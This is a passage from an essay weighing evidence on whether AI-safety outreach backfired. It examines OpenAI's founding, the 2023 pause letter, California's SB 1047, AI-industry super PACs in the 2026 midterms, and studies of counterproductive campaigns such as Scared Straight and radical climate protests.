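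The closest figures for engineers come from Field's survey, which found little resentment of safety work but can't show whether any scandal or warning had changed researchers' minds.

Larger polls of the public would be an inefficient way to fill the gap. If 1% of adults know of EA, pollsters would have to question about 40,000 people to find 400 who do, and few of those would be legislative aides or AI engineers. It would be cheaper to sample from staff directories and lists of conference authors, and to ask them the same questions every year. The surveys would have to start before the next scandal, because about a year after FTX, members misremembered how satisfied they had been after it by half a point.

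## Episodes in which outreach is said to have backfired

Whether warnings about AI helped to start the companies now building it has to be judged from emails, testimony and dates. No one surveyed OpenAI's founders when they started the company in 2015, and no one can test what they would have done without the books they had read. Assessing the damage that critics attribute to the 2023 letter calling for a pause, or the political fight over regulation, depends on the same kinds of evidence.

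### How to test a story about a single case

Political scientists call tracing the history of a case *process tracing*, and they classify evidence by how much it can prove. A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. For example, if a book inspired an investor to fund a lab, the investor must have come across the book's ideas before funding it. A claim that fails a hoop test is almost certainly false, but many false claims pass.

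Other evidence, known as a smoking gun, would nearly prove the claim. An example is a letter in which the investor names the book as the reason. Investors rarely write such letters, so failing to find one hardly counts against the claim. The table shows how each test should affect someone who starts out thinking a claim is as likely as not. The chances of finding the evidence are made up but reasonable.

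| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

Each claim also has to be more plausible than a rival explanation. Documents from the time deserve more trust than memories, especially memories recounted in a lawsuit.

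### Did warnings help to start the AI companies?

According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people in AI safety long avoided publicizing their worries, partly to avoid setting off a race to build superintelligence. Transformer says that *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the risk, "partially motivated OpenAI's founding". The article doesn't document this, but other records do.

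In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In early 2015 Sam Altman blogged that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He also recommended Bostrom's book and thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, for reading drafts of the post. That May, Altman emailed Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They announced OpenAI in December. Both men had clearly absorbed the warnings before they founded the company, which is necessary for the claim that the warnings contributed to its founding but does not prove it.

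The most direct evidence is a February 2023 tweet in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), had helped DeepMind get funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". But Altman wrote this about a prominent critic seven years after OpenAI was founded, and may have been teasing him. The 2015 documents are better evidence, though they point to Bostrom and MIRI more than to Yudkowsky personally.

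When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026, he testified under oath that the company's founding traced back to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). Musk recalled asking Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and Page replying that this would be fine as long as AI survived (Invezz, *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed*, 2026). Musk had a motive to tell it this way, since he was accusing OpenAI of betraying a mission to benefit humanity. The court didn't settle why the founders started OpenAI, because the judge accepted the jury's finding that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

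The main rival explanation is competition with Google. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) describes founders who feared that one technology giant would monopolise transformative AI and were soon consumed by their own power struggles. But this fear is hard to separate from the warnings. A possible Google monopoly on AI was a reason to start a new laboratory only for someone who already believed that AI would be extraordinarily powerful, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky had done a lot to spread that belief.

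The evidence that outreach backfired is weaker for DeepMind. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky had introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them some of their first funding. That introduction wasn't really a warning about AI, and one of the founders, Shane Legg, didn't need a warning to interest him in building superintelligent machines, because he had already written a doctoral thesis on them. MIRI was founded in 2000 to build advanced AI and only later focused on the danger.

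Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely over concerns about safety and direction. Jaan Tallinn, who says Yudkowsky's writing got him interested in AI risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Daniel Filan, one of the experts McLean interviewed, compared this to the three biggest oil companies all being "founded by people super concerned about climate change".

#### What would have happened anyway

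Evidence that warnings contributed to a company's founding doesn't establish how much they sped up AI. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built the first GPT on it a year later. Training a language model then took only a handful of specialised chips, which a university could have afforded, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Someone else would probably have built something similar soon.

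The later steps are harder to dismiss. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that Musk and Altman agreed at the trial that building AI would take enormous amounts of money. Few people in 2015 would have spent that money on AGI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google declared a "code red" and sped up its reviews of new products, and Microsoft's chief executive announced that a race had begun. If OpenAI hadn't existed, Google might have kept its own chatbots in the laboratory for longer.

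Estimating the acceleration requires guessing the chance that OpenAI wouldn't have existed without the warnings, and how much later today's AI would have arrived without OpenAI. Guesses of 10% and three months give an expected acceleration of nine days, while guesses of 80% and four years give more than three years. The emails and testimony don't rule out either pair.

Defenders of the warnings can accept all of this and still argue that less worried founders would have been worse. Altman added in 2023 that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for his part in it, because Altman thought an early start with gradual progress was safer than a late start with sudden progress. The warnings also created much of the AI safety field, since many of its best-known researchers say Yudkowsky's writing strongly influenced their decision to join. Without the warnings, companies might have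 moved more slowly, but with hardly anyone trying to make their systems safe.

I think the evidence is strong that warnings contributed to the founding of OpenAI, and moderate that people in the same circle helped DeepMind and Anthropic raise money. The evidence is weak on how much sooner AI arrived as a result. Whether the world is worse off also depends on what less worried founders would have done, which is a judgement that documents from 2015 can't settle.

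### The letter that asked for a pause

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. Critics say that it made the field look hysterical and that it discredited later warnings.

The letter drew public ridicule. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called it misleading and said its science-fiction dangers distracted from real ones. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose research the letter cited, accused it of fearmongering and hype. Pranksters added false signatures, including one for China's president, Xi Jinping. Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated a new AI company, so cynics could easily say he wanted his competitors to stop while he caught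 up.

The signatories themselves had many reservations. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read all of it. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and one said nothing else would have attracted as much.

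These interviews can't show whom the letter put off, because everyone interviewed had signed it. But they suggest that it could have done damage, because a reader who learned that some signatories rejected most of the text might reasonably give less weight to the next list of famous names. I know of no study that has tested this.

A claim of harm requires that somebody lost something, such as an ally, a donor or a vote. There is no obvious sign of such a loss. Two months after the pause letter, Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed it, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, which attracted more than 100,000 signatures. Neither the executives' signatures nor that response would have been likely if the pause letter had made such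 warnings too embarrassing to sign. Gebru and many of the other critics had objected to the institute's way of thinking about AI well before 2023, so the institute didn't lose their support because of the letter. A less visible loss, such as an official who stopped returning calls, could still have gone unnoticed.

No major company announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier and may not have been ready to start. Peter Reiner, who signed the letter, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down but conceded that it was impossible to know.

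Governments did more. In April, a group of European lawmakers working on the AI Act replied to the letter publicly. They distanced themselves from its more alarmist statements but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention. This is clear evidence that the letter had a small effect, since the lawmakers said they were responding to it. The White House's executive order on AI in October and Britain's AI safety summit in November are much harder to attribute to the letter. When it came out, ChatGPT had been available for four months and GPT-4 for eight days, and either could have prompted the same government action.

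There is strong evidence that people mocked the letter, but only weak evidence that the mockery harmed the movement. Defenders would add that if nobody had mocked the letter, nobody would have noticed it. That is often true, but defenders of any embarrassing campaign could say the same, so it shouldn't persuade anyone unless the campaign also produced a result like the lawmakers' reply.

### SB 1047

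Legislation provoked a more organised opposition. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the bill that Soares later judged too meek. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, so the link between safety campaigners and the bill is direct. The original bill would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue violators. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

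The bill's opponents may have been reacting to how campaigners had argued for it, or to the restrictions it would have placed on them. Some certainly attacked the argument, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who complained that delusional think tanks had pushed the illusion of existential risk. But OpenAI's position is hard to explain as a reaction to talk of extinction, because its chief executive had signed a statement about extinction the year before. The company objected that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that such regulation should be federal. It sent its letter of opposition about a week after Wiener had weakened the bill to meet industry concerns. This timing suggests that OpenAI didn't want a state law on frontier models, since an opponent provoked by shrill rhetoric might have accepted a milder bill.

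Newsom's veto message also suggests that he didn't think the campaigners were cranks. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security. The message was written for the public, and his private reasons may have been different. But if he had thought the campaigners were cranks, he could have gained some popularity with the technology industry by saying so.

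Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, and someone could argue that a calmer campaign would have won a stronger law in 2024. Still, if the first campaign had turned California's politicians against AI safety legislation, Wiener would have had trouble getting Newsom's signature so soon. The claim that outreach did lasting damage in California is therefore even weaker than the already weak claim that it caused the veto.

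### "Regulatory capture"

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests, for instance through rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

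Clark's essay seems to have been an occasion for Sacks's attack more than its cause. Sacks would have had a reason to criticise Anthropic that month even without the essay. Newsom had signed SB 53, with Anthropic's endorsement, two weeks earlier. The White House had favoured light regulation since January, and Sacks had supported the attempt to block state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July. The episode still resembles backlash, in that a senior official attacked a specific piece of outreach by name the day after it came out. It also fits Leicht's forecast that officials would use safety groups' money and motives as a reason to dismiss public concern.

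The essay may have affected which accusation he chose. A company that frightens people about its own product and then endorses rules for it is more easily suspected of acting for profit than an independent campaigner would be. But SB 53's strictest duties apply to large developers, including Anthropic, so the law is poorly suited to crushing startups, which weakens the accusation.

Nobody seems to have measured what harm the accusation did. A useful test would be whether lawmakers who had been working with Anthropic or the safety groups stopped afterwards, and whether they cited the accusation as a reason.

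### The industry's election money

By the time Sacks complained, the industry was already preparing for the 2026 elections. In *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, Moore (2025) reported the August 2025 launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It had $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and people connected to OpenAI, and it aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. The network resembles the imaginary trade association that hires lobbyists after seeing a safety group's advertisements, but nobody has published records of its deliberations, so it is unclear whether safety outreach prompted its launch.

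Some evidence suggests that the super PAC's backers were reacting to the warnings themselves. According to the Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025), one of the group's purposes was to "quash a philosophical debate" about AI overpowering humanity. Marc Andreessen, whose firm is among the largest donors, published an essay in June 2023 that called believers in AI risk a cult. This was a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement and eight months before California's SB 1047 was introduced, so the bill can't have caused the hostility. But he was already arguing against proposals to regulate AI as well as against the people making them.

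The prospect of regulation is apparently enough to make an industry spend heavily on politics, even without a campaign warning that its products could cause human extinction. The best evidence for this rival explanation comes from cryptocurrency. The crypto super PAC Fairshake, which counts Andreessen Horowitz among its main donors, had already spent heavily in 2024 to punish politicians who wanted tighter rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI donors are closely following that model, and that oil and drug companies have spent lavishly on politics for decades.

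The choice of targets also suggests that the donors mainly wanted to deter legislators from writing AI safety laws, rather than to silence a message. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future's most expensive target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group spent over $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the spending helped a candidate with the same message.

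Outreach still played a part, because safety campaigners helped to get the bills written and the bills attracted the money. But any successful campaign for binding rules would probably have had the same result, however politely the campaigners had argued. There is therefore good evidence that outreach led to opposition through proposed laws, but only weak evidence that a different message would have avoided it.

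#### Did the money do damage?

Opposition harms the cause only if it causes some loss, and early election results suggested that it might. After the New York primary, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won and only one had lost, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. This record is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because a group can raise its success rate by backing favourites. White (2026) gives the example of Fairshake in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Fairshake, which claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

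The industry's spending also prompted spending against it. Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February 2026, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast resources went to opponents of regulation. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him, so his defeat is poor evidence that industry money decides elections. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also warned against reading his defeat as a sign that candidates would now avoid supporting AI safety, and noted that the industry's groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters.

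After that race the industry became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million because it had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

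Leading the Future did badly in November. The most it spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, by Stan's count, to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts AI spending in that race at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

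AI safety campaigners could easily claim too much credit for this. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of their success to anger over data centers, which is a separate concern from extinction risk. Most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost their races. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 supporting a Republican in his primary, but he lost the general election in a district redrawn to favour his party. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent, who lost to a Democrat. A national swing towards the Democrats is enough to explain all of these results.

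The elections count against the claim that outreach provoked an opponent too powerful to resist. Leading the Future ended them with just over $20 million, and its cautious spending in the final months suggests it didn't expect voters to take its side. But the elections can't show whether the money intimidated legislators. If a state legislator quietly dropped a safety bill after seeing what happened to Bores, the movement would suffer a real loss that wouldn't appear in any election result. Researchers could look for such losses by comparing how many AI safety bills legislators introduced, weakened and abandoned before and after August 2025, in states where the super PACs were active and states where they weren't.

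The $8 million that companies spent to defeat the law's author suggests they expected the law to affect them, so defenders, who often say that opposition is a sign of effectiveness, have a better case here than they did with the pause letter. But companies would fight a badly designed law just as hard as a good one if both cost them the same amount, so the size of the opposition can't show whether the campaign was worth it.

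## What other fields have shown about campaigns that backfire

None of the AI episodes above had a control group. Researchers in other fields have sometimes had one, and in at least one case the comparison showed that a popular, well-meant programme was doing harm.

### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey started a programme, known as Scared Straight, to frighten teenagers out of crime. Teenagers who were in trouble with the law, or seemed likely to be, visited the prison and heard an aggressive talk from the inmates, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 young offenders had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. The documentary had no comparison group, but more than 30 jurisdictions soon copied the programme.

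*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) found nine trials, with 946 participants in total, that assigned some young people to a prison visit and others to no programme. Seven of the trials provided reoffending rates, and the table shows six of those trials. Each trial counted offences differently, so figures can be compared only within a row.

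| Trial | Reoffended after a visit | Reoffended without one |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 43% | 17% |
| Illinois, 1979 | 17% | 12% |
| Virginia, 1981 | 41% | 39% |
| Texas, 1981 (visit without counselling) | 36% | 28% |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 41% | 11% |
| California, 1983 | 81% | 67% |

The seventh trial, also in Michigan, found almost no difference. Petrosino and colleagues pooled all seven trials and estimated that the visits multiplied the odds of reoffending by about 1.7. That means that if 30 of 100 teenagers would have reoffended without a visit, about 42 would after one, with a margin of error from 33 to 53.

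Only the first Michigan trial and the New Jersey trial had statistically significant results on their own, so someone who read just one of the other five would have concluded that the programme had no clear effect. But all seven pointed towards harm, and if the visits did nothing, all seven would point the same way only about one time in 64. Pooling several small studies of AI outreach, like Field's, might also reveal an effect.

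Some of the trials had serious flaws. In New Jersey, three of the 11 agencies that referred teenagers didn't assign them correctly, and the second Michigan trial left out those who didn't turn up. Excluding the New Jersey trial lowers the estimate from 1.7 to 1.47, and excluding both trials gives 1.68. Both results are still significant. The trials are also old. The last was in 1992, and the producer of the original documentary says the programmes have changed a lot since then.

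The participants' opinions were misleading. In Illinois, the teenagers, parents and teachers surveyed all supported the visits. In California, the programme seemed to improve all eight attitudes the researcher measured, yet more of its participants were arrested. In response, officials there ended the evaluation but kept the programme.

Researchers could prove this harm because police and courts record offences whether or not anyone answers a survey. They could also assign the visits at random, and most needed to wait only three to 12 months for a result. Reoffending was common, so the studies could use small samples. By the earlier formula, about 250 teenagers per group are enough to detect a rise in reoffending from 30% to 42%. Among AI safety projects, fellowships and career advice services with more applicants than places come closest to meeting these conditions, and a popular book is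 far from meeting them.

Scared Straight is a useful warning for AI safety programmes that treat participants' satisfaction as evidence of success. It is weaker evidence against frightening messages, because it tried to change teenagers' own behaviour, whereas most warnings about AI ask people to support limits on somebody else. It also isn't clear that fear caused the harm. Petrosino and colleagues initially suspected that harsher talks did more damage, but the 1967 Michigan programme, which apparently consisted only of tours, had one of the worst results.

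### The backfire effect

A 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the idea that facts can backfire famous. When conservatives read that there had been no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, they became more convinced that they had been found. The sample was about 130 college students, a quarter of them conservative, according to *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”*. That is about 33 conservatives, split between those who saw the correction and those who didn't.

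Wood and Porter (2016) looked for the same effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. The final version of the paper covers corrections on 52 issues, tested with more than 10,100 people. They deliberately chose polarised subjects where a backfire seemed likely, but none of the corrections backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their own side.

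Party loyalty still mattered. Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016) that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other party. The two researchers also said they weren't dismissing decades of research on motivated reasoning. Although corrections backfired on none of the 52 issues, they could still backfire on up to about 6% of similar ones, if the 52 were a fair sample. But the effect now looks rare at most, and contradicting an audience's beliefs isn't enough reason to assume that a message backfired.

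In a summary also titled *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Flynn and Li suggest that most people avoid the mental effort of arguing against a correction. If so, listeners will seldom refute a clumsy advocate's argument on their own, which makes accidental inoculation less likely.

These results are fairly reassuring for AI safety campaigners, because AI is probably less partisan than many of the issues Wood and Porter chose, and the controlled experiments with AI messages also found little sign of backfire. However, the corrections dealt with facts that people could look up. A warning that AI may kill everyone is a forecast that people can't check, so they may judge it by what they think of the person making it.

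### Radical flanks

Critics of PauseAI's protests fear that the protesters will make moderate safety groups look extreme too, which would be a negative radical flank effect. Researchers have found both negative and positive radical flank effects in other movements.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a group whose demands and tactics were either moderate or radical. They then all read the same description of a second, moderate group. In the climate experiment, the activists with radical tactics damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

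Radical tactics made the group that used them less popular but raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. The moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison, and people identified with them more. Support for the wider cause didn't fall.

Radical demands, by contrast, had no clear effect on support for the moderates. In the climate experiment, some participants read that the first group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and others read that it wanted a 15-year phase-out for cars and buildings. Average support for the moderate group differed by less than one point out of 100 between these participants, with a margin of error of roughly three points. If AI is similar, a group that demands a total halt to AI development may make itself unpopular without much effect on support for its moderate allies. That should slightly reassure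 the experts McLean interviewed who worried about extreme views, though not necessarily those who worried about protests.

The best-known test outside the laboratory took place in November 2022, when the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and rose more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the study in *Nature Sustainability* as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

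The United Nations climate conference overlapped with the protest, and people who followed the news that fortnight would probably have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that if general climate news were responsible, awareness of Just Stop Oil might also have gone with support for climate policies, but it went only with support for Friends of the Earth. This is only a partial answer, because news can raise a charity's profile without changing anyone's mind about policy. In the survey, people who already felt distant from Friends of the Earth also tended to become less supportive of climate policies as they learned more about Just Stop Oil, which may be a sign of polarisation but could easily be chance.

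A French experiment is harder to reconcile with these results. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, researchers randomly assigned 8,001 people to a control condition or to one of four protests: a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and the drop was larger for more extreme protests. A more moderate group gained no support. A small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of a gain, because groups of about 1,600 people are large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

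Almost all studies find that radical tactics hurt the activists who use them, but they disagree about whether the cause also loses support. In Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The activist's dilemma* (2020), extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two newer experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which disruptive protests damaged the activists' image without reducing support for the wider movement or for climate action. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) likewise found that people disliked obstructive protests but didn't significantly change their views on the climate goals.

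#### When radicals help and when they hurt

Moderates seem to do best when the public can tell them apart from radicals. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, found that a radical flank increased support for a moderate group only if the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, and not if they endorsed them.

A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, as summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that radical groups usually either raise or lower support for moderates, and that a negative effect seems more likely when violence is involved. Simpson and colleagues' stone-throwers are a partial exception, but they were fictional, so there were no real victims to appear in news coverage.

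A campaign's effect on opinion also depends on the audience. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments about the moderate Fridays for Future and the more radical Last Generation. After a month with more coverage of Last Generation, comments on left-leaning sites became more favourable to Fridays for Future, while those on right-leaning sites became less favourable. These effects didn't last. An average across the two audiences could have hidden both changes, though people who comment on news sites aren't typical of the public.

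Mayrhofer and colleagues also suggest why experiments find more harm than studies of real protests. Experiments with invented groups measure a first reaction, which may be mostly annoyance, whereas the public has had time to get used to real activists. Since most people have never seen a protest about AI, the experiments may currently be the better guide to how they would react.

A campaign can also do harm that opinion surveys miss. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) asks separately whether the group turned the public against its demands, turned the public against climate activism, damaged climate policy, or increased repression of protest. It found that Just Stop Oil hadn't turned the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero policies, and that the group had forced politicians to talk about new oil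 and gas licences. The group's effects on support for the climate movement and on repression were less clear. In July 2024, courts sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison. Someone who thinks AI protests are counterproductive should say which of these harms they expect.

Experiments also differ from real campaigns in how activists are described. *Do Words Matter* (2026) notes that flank experiments have used neutral descriptions, while press coverage is often slanted. Berglund and colleagues found the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of the *Daily Mail*'s articles mentioning Just Stop Oil over two years.

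The positive flank effect could well carry over to AI, since it appeared in two quite different movements and relies on a simple comparison that people could make about any cause. But people can only make the comparison if they know there are two groups. Social Change Lab warned that the effect may work best in large movements with distinct factions, and 92% of people in its survey said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Few people could name two AI safety groups or explain how they differ. Simpson and colleagues add that opponents could weaken or even reverse the effect by convincing the public that radicals and moderates are the same group. Sacks does roughly this with the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", and shared funders would make the charge easier to believe, as Leicht predicted.

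### The climate megastudy

Climate researchers have also run one of the largest experiments on persuasion. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a task that paid for tree planting.

An intervention designed to arouse negative emotions raised willingness to share information by 12.1%, by far the largest effect that Vlasceanu and colleagues highlight. But making climate change feel closer increased belief the most (2.3%), and writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most (2.6%). No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it. A campaigner who measured only sharing could therefore choose a message that had no effect on a harder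 task like tree planting, or even discouraged it.

The effects were largely limited to people who weren't climate sceptics. For people who are still uncertain, Vlasceanu recommended talking about local consequences, the effects on their children within a couple of decades, and what people can achieve together, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). The team was then starting a similar project on climate advocacy, which is closer than tree planting to what AI safety campaigners want from their audience.

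AI campaigns may well have the same problem, because they also often count views and shares, and Battiston and colleagues' balanced message about AI had similarly mixed effects. However, many participants in the megastudy had already made up their minds about climate change. Fewer people have settled views on AI, so a single message about it might change behaviour by more than a few per cent, for better or worse.
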